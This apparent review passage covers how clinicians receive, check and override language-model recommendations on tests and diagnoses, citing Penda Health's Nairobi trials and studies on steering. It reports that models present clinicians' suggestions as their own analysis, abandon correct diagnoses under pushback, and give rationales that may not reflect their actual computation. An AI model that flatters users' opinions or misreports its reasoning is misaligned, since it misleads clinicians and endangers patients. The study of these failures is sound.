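A single recommendation produced the highest score, although the researchers had expected that less prescriptive advice might protect physicians from the software's mistakes. Only its advantage over "options to avoid" was statistically significant, and no form of advice was significantly better than no advice.

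Physicians who saw one poor recommendation often picked a similar but better treatment. Some wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. Several who saw multiple options found them confusing, and one complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". But physicians also moved towards the exact treatment recommended about as much when it was bad as when it was good.

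A doctor can improve a poor fluid recommendation by giving somewhat more or less than it suggests. Tests offer fewer in-between choices, so the benefit may not carry over to them. Still, both experiments support showing one recommended test first, with a reason for it. Alternatives can be available with one click. For the differential, clinicians should write their own list first and then see what the model would add.

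### What a written rationale can show

A language model writes its rationale in the same way as its recommendation, by generating text that is likely to follow what came before, so the rationale may not describe the computation behind the recommendation. If the model names a test before giving reasons, the written reasons cannot have produced the choice. Reasons written first can influence the choice, but they may omit other influences, such as a diagnosis a nurse entered at triage. Researchers call such explanations unfaithful. Spitzer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasons did best in their experiment, but they acknowledge that unfaithful explanations are of little help in verifying a model's reasoning.

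ACTMED is a partial exception because its software selects the test with a formula. The probabilities and the arithmetic show why one test ranked above another, but not how the model arrived at the probabilities.

An unfaithful rationale can still be useful if it contains claims the clinician can check. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model's output described a patient as having a fever. A participant pointed out that the vignette didn't say so, and the model's reply confirmed that a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C) was below the usual cutoff. The participant didn't need to know how the model worked to find the mistake.

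| Part of the rationale | How to check it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A finding about the patient | Compare it with the record or the patient | Whether the finding influenced the recommendation |
| A guideline or cited study | Read the passage and see whether it covers this patient | Whether the model overlooked a better source |
| Arithmetic | Repeat it | Whether the starting figures are right |
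| The model's own probability | Compare many such estimates with what happened to patients | Whether it is right for this patient |
| An account of how the model weighed the evidence | No direct check | Whether the account is true |

Clinicians do not always make these checks. With step-by-step advice, radiologists accepted correct diagnoses about as often when the explanation contained errors (94.0%) as when it was sound (90.8%). *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two earlier experiments on explanations. Jabbour and colleagues found that visual explanations did not remove the harm from systematically biased advice. Umerenkov and colleagues found that written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, despite containing a fair number of errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to software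 as its advice becomes harder to verify. A short rationale with sources should therefore be safer than a long, fluent one.

Citations can also mislead. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each passage CORA cited supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and the physician had initially been right, physicians who thought none of the passages supported CORA kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one did kept theirs in 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so the answer may have persuaded some of them before they judged the passages, making them more generous.

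A passage can be about the right disease and drug without proving the claim. Chanda and colleagues propose testing displays that show whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject. The displays would also require an explicit check before the physician changes an answer.

### Probabilities and the finding that would change the advice

None of these trials measured the effect of adding a probability to the recommendation. The threshold model gives a good reason to include one, since it starts from the probability of disease. Wang and colleagues also recommend interfaces that make uncertainty visible. But a number can make weak advice look well founded, and models often output nearly the same confidence for right and wrong answers.

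A reasonable compromise is for the software to show a probability only when someone has checked it against patient outcomes, and to label its source. Clinicians can more easily question an average for similar patients than a number the model generated for the individual patient. If neither kind of number has been checked, the software should instead describe what would follow from each possible test result.

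The software should also show which finding would change its advice. This is again a judgment, because no trial here tested it separately. Showing the finding gives the clinician one specific thing to look for, often something that isn't in the record. The clinician can also enter the changed finding and ask again to see whether the advice changes.

### Loss of skill

Reviewing a recommendation takes much the same skill as making one. A clinician who always reads the model's suggestion first gets less practice at forming a differential and choosing tests, and could become worse at noticing when the suggestion is wrong.

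There is little direct evidence that this happens. Medical Economics reports that researchers found a decline in skill among endoscopists exposed to AI-assisted colonoscopy. Finding abnormalities on a video image is a different skill from choosing a test, and may fade at a different rate. Researchers also have to rule out other workplace changes, such as a heavier caseload, before attributing such a decline to AI.

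The trials in this section could not have detected a loss of skill, because most lasted little more than an hour per participant and none followed the participants afterwards. Spitzer and colleagues call for studies that include such follow-up.

The risks may be greatest for trainees. Less experienced clinicians tend to gain the most from AI advice, but in the mammogram experiment they were also the most easily misled. Trainees who rely on a model from the start may never learn to work without it. As a precaution, a hospital could ask clinicians to record their own choice before seeing the model's recommendation and to handle some cases unaided. It could then track their unaided accuracy from year to year.

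### A specimen recommendation

The example below combines the elements discussed above. The patient and the figures are invented, and no trial has tested this exact combination. The suspected disease is a blood clot in the lung, and the D-dimer blood test has an assumed sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 40%.

| Element | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|
| Patient | Woman, 46. Two days of sharp chest pain when breathing in. Nine-hour flight last week. Pulse 92, oxygen saturation 98%, no leg swelling. |
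| Clinician's own choice, entered first | CT scan of the lung arteries |
| Recommendation | Do a D-dimer before deciding on the scan. |
| Reason | The guideline advises against a scan for patients at low or intermediate risk who have a negative D-dimer. (Opens the passage.) |
| If negative | The probability of a clot falls from 15% to about 1%. This is below the hospital's 2% limit for scanning, so no scan. |
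| If positive | The probability rises to about 22%. Do the scan. |
| Source of the 15% | Hospital average for patients in this risk group, not the model's estimate |
| What would change this advice | Falling blood pressure or oxygen, or anything that puts the starting probability above about 21%, such as an earlier clot |
| Not covered by this test | Heart attack, torn aorta, collapsed lung. The record contains no electrocardiogram or chest X-ray. |

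The clinician can check the arithmetic in a minute. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.03 ÷ 0.40, or 0.075, which lowers the probability from 15% to about 1%.

Suppose the patient then mentions that she had a clot ten years ago, which isn't in her record. The clinician might put the starting probability at 30%. A negative D-dimer would lower that only to about 3%, still above the hospital's limit, so the clinician should reject the recommendation and order the scan.

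## Accepting, changing or overriding a recommendation

An override is a clinician's decision to refuse or change a model's recommendation. For example, the clinician who learns of an earlier clot and orders the scan instead of the recommended D-dimer has overridden the model. The case for letting models recommend tests relies heavily on clinicians overriding the bad recommendations. Hospitals have more than twenty years of experience with overrides of drug alerts, and much of it is discouraging.

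### Ignored drug alerts

Electronic prescribing software can warn doctors about an allergy, an unusual dose or a clash with another drug. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which prescribers overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. Where reviewers checked the overrides, they judged 29.4% to 100% of them appropriate.

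Doctors at two hospitals in Riyadh overrode 95.2% of the 4.4 million medication alerts that decision support software generated in about two and a half years (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*). On the wards, the software generated more than three alerts for every drug ordered. Two pharmacists judged 79% of a sample of 307 overrides appropriate, but only 43% of those of alerts about newly recorded drug allergies. This pattern fits alert fatigue, in which people who see too many irrelevant warnings start dismissing important ones too.

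A high override rate doesn't show whether the doctors or the alerts are at fault. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, researchers sampled 496 overrides from the 62 providers who overrode drug-interaction alerts most often, and still judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate.

Making a recommendation hard to override can put patients at risk by delaying treatment they need. Penn Medicine describes a trial of an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. After 57.2% of these alerts, the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because the alert had delayed needed drugs for four patients, though none of them were harmed.

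### Designing the override

The software should never place an order without approval. It can draft the order, but if the clinician doesn't respond, nothing should happen.

Refusing a recommendation should take no more effort than accepting it. If accepting takes one click and refusing takes a menu and a text box, a busy clinician has a reason unrelated to the patient to accept. A third button should let the clinician change the order, for example from a CT scan to an ultrasound.

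The clinician should record a short reason, but making this compulsory doesn't guarantee a useful reason. The Riyadh software required doctors to pick a reason from a list. In 81% of overrides they chose either "no overridden reason selected" or "physician approved override", neither of which explains the override. When they typed a reason instead, 68% of the entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

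A better list would be short, and every reason on it would lead to some action. The list below is a suggestion, based on the mistakes models make when choosing tests.

| Reason for refusing or changing the test | What someone can do about it |
|---|---|
| The model lacked a fact about the patient | Add the fact and ask again |
| The result already exists | Find out why the model couldn't see it |
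| The result would not change the treatment | Check the treatment threshold the software uses |
| The patient declined, or the test is unavailable | Offer an alternative |
| The clinician disagrees with the reasoning | Have a colleague review the case later |

Clinicians sometimes override a recommendation because they plan to do something later, and software could check whether they do it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time, most often because they intended to repeat the measurement.

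If the model flags something that could kill the patient within hours, and the clinician rejects the advice or doesn't respond, the software should alert a colleague who can examine the patient. It shouldn't block the first clinician's treatment meanwhile, given what happened in the Penn trial. The studies described here didn't test alerting a colleague, so this recommendation is a matter of judgment.

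Finally, someone should regularly review the records, including those of recommendations that clinicians accepted. Reviewers need to know what the test showed and what the patient turned out to have, or they can't tell whether the clinician or the model was right when the two disagreed.

Reviews can also find faults in the software or the data. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* includes a suicide-risk alert that relied on any diagnosis in the patient's problem list, such as depression, instead of the reason for admission. A clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* described allergy warnings that appeared with every opioid order because somebody had once recorded itching as an allergy. Correcting that one entry would stop the warnings. Where there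 are too many comments to read, a language model can summarise them, as in *Why do users override alerts?*

### Advice on request in Nairobi

The best evidence on how clinicians respond to a language model's advice in real care comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship and works without a doctor present. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes and plan after the clinician has written them, which is the reverse of the order in a system like ACTMED. The results are therefore better evidence of how clinicians treat advice than of whether a model should propose the first test.

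In the first version of the tool, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Clinicians might skip the tool when a case looked familiar. The researchers recommend looking for alternatives to on-request advice, because overconfident clinicians are likely to underuse it.

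In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians used this version of the system. The advice was potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%). Clinicians acted on 58% of that advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice.

Inertia may partly explain why clinicians appeared to follow harmful advice and ignore good advice. Most of the 37 most serious cases were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who changed nothing would count as having followed harmful advice in such a case, and as having ignored the model's advice when it was good.

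### Advice that appears by itself

The second version of AI Consult runs whenever the clinician finishes a part of the record. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can choose to open. A red pop-up signals a possible danger, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the plan unchanged.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that much of the work went into timing and thresholds. Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. At first, red alerts also appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that rule.

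Korom and colleagues then compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given half the clinicians the tool. Physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. The table gives the reduction in errors with the tool, and the error rate by the colour of the model's final alert.

| | Fewer errors with the tool | Error rate, final alert red | Yellow | Green |
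|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The tool helped least with tests. Tests were also the only area where the colour of the alert didn't distinguish good choices from bad ones, although few visits ended with a red alert about tests, so the error rate for those visits is imprecise. Even so, this is more evidence that these models, or at least GPT-4o, are relatively weak at choosing tests. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

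Showing clinicians the alerts achieved little at first. Penda also ran the tool for a group of clinicians who couldn't see its alerts, to compare the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. That share began at 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, coached clinicians, and told each of them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

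The share of visits that triggered a red alert on the first check also fell, from 45% to 35%. This suggests that clinicians were learning from the tool, although some may only have learned to write notes that avoided red alerts.

Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts rewards them for obeying wrong alerts as well as right ones. One clinician complained that the tool flagged injections in red even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. A fairer measure would count only the alerts that reviewers considered correct.

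One death during the study shows why a second person matters. The patient was an infant who came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The model issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but red alerts did not yet display reliably, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, smaller trial, which ran between April and July 2025 and was designed mainly to measure patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with the tool (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered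 a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians judged each possible failure without knowing which group the clinician was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 means fewer failures with the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a benefit. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

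The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious for a tool that only gives advice. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Clinicians' notes were better with the tool. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and with the tool the odds were 1.74 times as high for an appropriate diagnosis, 1.71 times as high for an appropriate treatment plan and 1.68 times as high for a comprehensive note. However, clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in diabetes testing. Among adults whom clinicians classed as at risk,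 5.1% had a test with the tool and 5.8% had one without it.

Patients in the trial had 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. The trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

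The raw figures slightly favour working without the tool, while the adjusted figure favours the tool, probably because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. The researchers randomized clinicians, not patients, so the two groups could have very different numbers of patients at each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585.

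The table below combines those patient numbers with invented failure rates, in which treatment fails four times as often at Zimmerman as at Pipeline and the tool prevents a quarter of the failures at both.

| | Patients with the tool | Failure rate | Patients without | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 1,088 | 3% | 401 | 4% |
| Pipeline | 90 | 0.75% | 585 | 1% |
| Both together | 1,178 | 2.8% | 986 | 2.2% |

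The tool probably does better at each clinic but worse in the total because most of its patients were at the clinic where treatment fails more often, a pattern called Simpson's paradox. Agweyu and colleagues do not give the number of failures at each clinic, so this explanation is unconfirmed. Adjustment largely avoids the paradox by comparing clinicians with others at the same clinic. A few busy clinicians with unusually many failures could also distort the raw total.

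The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it doesn't prove a benefit. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which restates the adjusted odds ratio, although there were more actual failures with the tool. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, which tends to make the clinics agree.

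### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's physician panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of them safe and appropriate (49.4% definitely and 42.4% mostly) and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

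That last figure, 71.6%, is a share of all decisions, including decisions to follow the advice, not of refusals alone. Clinicians refused outright in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions involved following the advice at least partly. The main problem was probably that clinicians followed only part of some sound advice. An override record that only distinguishes "accepted" from "refused" would not show this, so the software should record which parts of a recommendation the clinician used.

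The panel may also have judged some clinicians too harshly, because a clinician may have had a good reason for a decision but never written it down.

### When review adds accuracy

Whether review makes the final answer more accurate depends on which advice the clinician refuses. Let m be the share of cases in which the model is right, and c the share in which the clinician would be right alone. Let a be the share of right advice that the clinician accepts, and b the share of wrong advice. A clinician who refuses sets the advice aside and uses their own answer, which may turn out to be the same. Together they are right in this share of cases:

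m × [a + (1 − a) × c] + (1 − m) × (1 − b) × c

Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and the clinician 70%.

| Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 84.1% |
| 95% | 30% | 93.6% |
| 22% | 58% | 71.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 90.0% |

In the first row, the model is right about 900 of 1,000 patients. The clinician refuses 360 of those 900 recommendations and gets 108 of the patients wrong. The model is wrong about the other 100 patients, and the clinician refuses 70 of those recommendations and gets 49 of the patients right. Review therefore prevents 49 errors and adds 108, so the clinician and model together do worse than the model alone, but much better than the clinician alone.

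In the second row, the clinician rejects correct advice much less often, and review prevents far more errors than it adds. With these figures, the clinician has to accept about 82% of the correct advice for review to prevent as many errors as it adds. The third row uses the acceptance rates from the first version of AI Consult. A clinician who responded to advice that way would hardly benefit from a much more accurate model.

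The calculation assumes that the clinician's own answer is right 70% of the time, whether or not the model is right and whether or not the clinician accepts its advice. In practice, cases that are hard for the model are often hard for the clinician too, as in the Polish study. If the clinician were right in only 30% of the cases the model got wrong, but still right in 70% overall, accuracy in the second row would fall from 93.6% to about 91%.

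Independence can also fail in a helpful way, because clinicians may refuse mainly when they know something the model doesn't, such as the clot missing from the patient's record. If they were right 90% of the time when they refused, even the clinician in the first row would reach 92.7%, better than the model alone. So a hospital should measure both how often clinicians refuse and how often they are right when they do.

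Getting a second opinion on every refusal would raise accuracy from 84.1% to 89.1%, if the second clinician judged independently and had the same habits as the clinician in the first row. But the second clinician would have to look at 430 of every 1,000 patients, so it makes sense to reserve second opinions for urgent cases.

Accuracy also treats all errors as equal. In the first row, review would still be worthwhile if the errors it prevented were on average more than about 2.2 times as harmful as those it added. This could be true if clinicians are good at spotting dangerous recommendations, such as an invasive test for a frail patient, and the ones they refuse by mistake are mostly harmless.

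### What an override protects against, and what it costs

Overriding a recommendation works best when the clinician can recognise that it is wrong, for example because it ignores an allergy or repeats yesterday's blood test. It offers little protection against automation bias, mistakes the clinician shares with the model, or the model's failure to recommend a needed test.

Penda's approach deals with omissions better because the model checks the clinician's plan for gaps. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert recommended checking his heart because his pulse was fast. Njeri listened with a stethoscope and heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri was free to ignore the alert, and the examination carried almost no risk.

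The most obvious drawback is the extra time. In the earlier Penda study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the difference grew with the number of checks the tool ran. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay isn't inevitable. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, and an extra 3.4 minutes for each of six patients would add about 20 minutes.

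The larger harm may come from clinicians refusing good advice. Making recommendations harder to refuse would reduce this harm, but would also make it harder for clinicians to reject bad advice. Showing fewer alerts, at better times, avoids that trade-off. A hospital could start by removing the recommendations that its clinicians usually refuse with good reason.

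## Asking again with new results

When a clinician rejects a recommendation because the model lacked a fact, the next step is to supply the fact and ask again. The clinician should also ask again when a new test result arrives. The model's new answer should depend only on the evidence about the patient, but in experiments the clinician's opinion and the model's own previous answer also changed it, sometimes substantially.

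### What to put in the question

Suppose the woman with chest pain has a D-dimer result of 300 ng/mL. Laboratories report this test in two kinds of unit, with a usual cutoff of 500 in one and about 250 in the other, so 300 could be negative or positive. Troponin, a blood test for heart damage, can still be normal an hour after a heart attack begins. When clinicians ask the model again, they therefore need to include the kind of unit and how long after symptoms began the blood was drawn, along with the result.

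1. Add the result with the time of the sample, the units, the laboratory's normal range and any reason to doubt it, such as a blurred scan.
2. Correct errors and gaps in the summary itself, such as the missing clot from ten years ago. A correction added further down leaves two contradictory versions in the text.
3. List the tests already done, those still awaiting results and those the hospital can't do.
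4. Ask for a revised differential and the next test, with the finding responsible for each change.
5. Compare the new differential with the last one. If a disease has moved up or down, a new finding should explain why.

Hsu and colleagues used a similar follow-up prompt in their benchmark. It included the new results, every test ordered so far, the unavailable tests and the model's reasoning from the last two rounds, and it told the model not to repeat orders. It also told the model to treat an unavailable test as a reason to consider other diagnoses, an instruction hospitals shouldn't copy. A test was unavailable in the benchmark because the original case report didn't include it, which hinted at a different diagnosis, but a hospital test can be unavailable for reasons unrelated to the patient's disease, such as a broken scanner.

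A clinician can also enter a hypothetical test result to see what it would change. This is a manual version of the simulation ACTMED runs. The clinician should label the result as hypothetical, enter it in a separate conversation and keep it out of the patient's record. Otherwise the model or a colleague may later mistake it for a real one.

### Two results in a row

The earlier example had a patient with a 30% probability of disease and two available tests. Test A has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and a positive result raises the probability to 66%, or odds of 1.93. Test B has 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If B is also positive, its likelihood ratio of 12 raises the odds to 23.1, a probability of 96%. If B is negative, its likelihood ratio of 0.42 lowers the odds to 0.81, a probability of 45%.

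These figures are correct only if B is as accurate in people who tested positive on A as in everyone else, which often isn't the case. If both tests measure blood markers that rise with inflammation, a patient with some other inflammatory disease may well test positive on both.

The table shows the effect in 1,000 such patients, of whom 300 have the disease. B has the same overall sensitivity and specificity in both columns, but in the second, 28 of B's 35 false positives are people A also wrongly flagged, and B misses 24 of the 30 sick people A missed.

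| | Independent errors | Errors that tend to coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people positive on both tests | 162 | 174 |
| Healthy people positive on both tests | 7 | 28 |
| Probability of disease, both positive | 96% | 86% |
| Probability of disease, A positive and B negative | 45% | 46% |
| Probability of disease, both negative | 2% | 4% |

If the treatment is dangerous and its threshold is 90%, the probability in the first column would justify treating a patient with two positive results, but the probability in the second would not. In the extreme case, where everyone who tests positive on B has also tested positive on A, two positive results give 84%, the same as a positive result on B alone.

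The calculation requires B's accuracy among people who have already tested positive on A. If nobody has measured that, the clinician should treat 96% as probably too high, and preferably choose a second test that works differently from the first.

A model that revises its differential in words shows no calculation, so a clinician can't easily tell whether it has counted related findings twice. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives its top mark only to models that avoid this double counting and also account for the starting probability and the strength of the new evidence. *MedClarify* (2026) warns that simply adding new findings to the case description can produce inconsistent rankings from one turn to the next, so its software updates each disease's probability with Bayes' rule. The calculation is traceable, but it would still count related findings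 twice if the likelihood of each new finding were set without accounting for the earlier ones.

Real results usually make a differential more accurate. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) tracked an AI agent's differential after every action in 546 hospital admissions. The agent ranked the true disease first in 71.4% of runs from the history alone and in 93.3% after the work-up. In about three-quarters of the runs analysed, the largest rise in probability followed a test that the relevant guideline uses to make the diagnosis.

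### When the question contains an opinion

Steering is a change in a model's output caused by an opinion in the user's question. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured it with 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, most of them at several reasoning settings, for a total of 21 configurations.

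Each configuration answered every case 20 times under each of three conditions. In the first, it received only the case. In the second, it also received a clinician's opinion, with a differential that included the right diagnosis and a list of sensible next steps. In the third, the researchers deleted the right diagnosis from that differential and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. They prompted the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

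| Change in how often the model's differential included the right diagnosis | Sound opinion | Misleading opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Average | +20.4 points | −5.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning (least affected) | +9.2 points | +0.2 points |
| Most affected model | +44.2 points (Qwen3 without reasoning) | −29.8 points (GPT-4o) |
| Configurations with a significant change | 21 of 21 | 14 of 21 |

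Part of the 20-point gain came from copying. The sound opinion contained the answer, so a model could score by repeating it, and the experiment can't separate copying from better reasoning. Models certainly copied, since the share of runs in which the model gave at least three of the clinician's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8% after it saw those steps. Because the model presents these steps as its own analysis, a clinician could easily mistake them for an independent second opinion.

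The average loss was 5.4 points, but some failures were severe. Lopez and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 25 real opinions from the trial by Everett and colleagues, choosing ones in which the clinician had missed both the diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. In three of the five cases these opinions covered, the model still listed the right diagnosis every time, but in another its success rate fell from 90% to 2.2%.

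The misleading opinions in the main experiment only omitted the correct disease. In a further experiment, the researchers argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model had chosen the correct one, and for the correct diagnosis when it had chosen a wrong one. GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis 97% of the time and accepted a correction 100% of the time, so its agreement was almost no evidence that a diagnosis was correct. GPT-5 with reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but it accepted a correction only about 27% of the time. A clinician with the correct diagnosis may be unable to persuade such a model.

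Adding supporting reasons to an assertion had no consistent effect. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis more often when the assertion came with reasons (45.7%) than when it came without them (16.5%), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so less often (42.9% with reasons, 73.9% without).

A wrong opinion misleads a model more if it seems to come from a doctor. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven models diagnose 1,035 cases, then told them that either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. Every model was less accurate after the clinicians' opinion than after the neighbours', by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. The two messages also differed in other wording, but GPT-5-mini was still less accurate after the clinicians' opinion (64.9% against 71.8%) when only the description of the source changed. The gap was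 particularly large in the four models built for medicine, so choosing a medical model does not prevent the problem.

### Harmful suggestions, and two ways to reduce them

Clinicians in the steering study rated how badly each misleading next step could harm the patient. The researchers then counted how many of these steps each model repeated in at least one of its 20 runs. They also tried a filter that keeps a recommendation only if it appears in more than half of the runs.

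| Worst likely harm from the suggestion | Repeated in at least one run | Left after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

These are averages over the 21 configurations. For ten of them, the filter removed every potentially fatal suggestion, but 29.6% still got through with GPT-4o. (The percentages imply that there were only 27 such suggestions.)

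The table exaggerates the benefit to a clinician who would otherwise ask once. A suggestion that appears in one run out of 20 counts as repeated in the middle column, yet that clinician would have only a 5% chance of seeing it. The filter also removed an average of 20.5% of the 214 helpful steps in the sound opinions. It kept 73.1%, and the models never repeated the rest. The filter makes most sense for tests and treatments that could hurt somebody. If applied to the differential, it might remove a dangerous disease that the model mentions only occasionally but the clinician would want to see.

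The other remedy is for the clinician to express doubt. The researchers added a two-sentence statement before the clinician's opinion. It began "I am not confident in my diagnostic reasoning for this case" and asked for an independent analysis. Without this statement, a misleading opinion cut GPT-5's rate of including the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, with smaller losses for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Adding it reversed the losses in all three models, and they still benefited from sound opinions.

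Models also repeated fewer of the harmful steps across runs. The share of moderately harmful steps that appeared in most runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%, averaged over the three models and three prompts (this one and two related ones). The share for potentially fatal steps fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%, and GPT-5 did not consistently improve on these.

The study's supplement raises a doubt about this result. Its sample prompt, meant to show a misleading opinion with the added statement, instead contains the right diagnosis and sensible next steps. This is probably a copying mistake, since models that saw the right diagnosis should have scored far higher than they did unaided, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached only 73.0%, against 70.5% unaided.

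The added sentences contain both an admission of doubt and a request for independence, so the experiment can't show which part worked. Hospitals can use both without settling this, by having their software attach them to every opinion, including those from clinicians who feel sure.

### Asking without the opinion, then with it

As with the original recommendation, the model should answer from the facts alone before it sees the clinician's opinion. A second question can then add the opinion and the statement of doubt. If the answer changes, the clinician should look for a finding that justifies the change. If there isn't one, the model is probably repeating the clinician's opinion, and its second answer shouldn't count as confirmation.

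The second question is still worth asking when the clinician suspects a disease that the model hasn't listed, because the answer may include a finding for or against that disease. For a routine re-query after a blood test, the first question is enough.

The clinician should keep opinions out of the first question but include the observations behind them, because the model needs those. For example, instead of "looks septic", the clinician should enter the mottled skin and breathing rate of 32 a minute that led to that opinion.

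### Starting afresh or continuing the conversation

The model's earlier answers can also influence its new ones. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) had models estimate several times during a patient's first day of intensive care whether the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The models made each estimate both with and without seeing their previous one. In the main model, Qwen3-8B, seeing the previous estimate made the new one less accurate in 46.2% of comparisons and more accurate in 30.3%.

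The researchers then replaced the previous estimate with an invented figure and kept the patient's data the same. Changing that figure from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points on average. A starting probability should normally influence the answer, but here it added little information because the data supplied each time already covered the previous 24 hours. Warning the model that its previous estimate might be wrong or outdated slightly increased its errors.

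All eight models in the study were small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B was barely better than chance at the task. Stronger models may behave differently. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* let models revise their answers as findings arrived. GPT-5-mini corrected a wrong first answer in 20.0% of its medical examination cases and changed a right one to a wrong one in 1.7%. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 9.6% and 16.0%. So a good model can recover from a poor early answer if it gets new evidence during the conversation.

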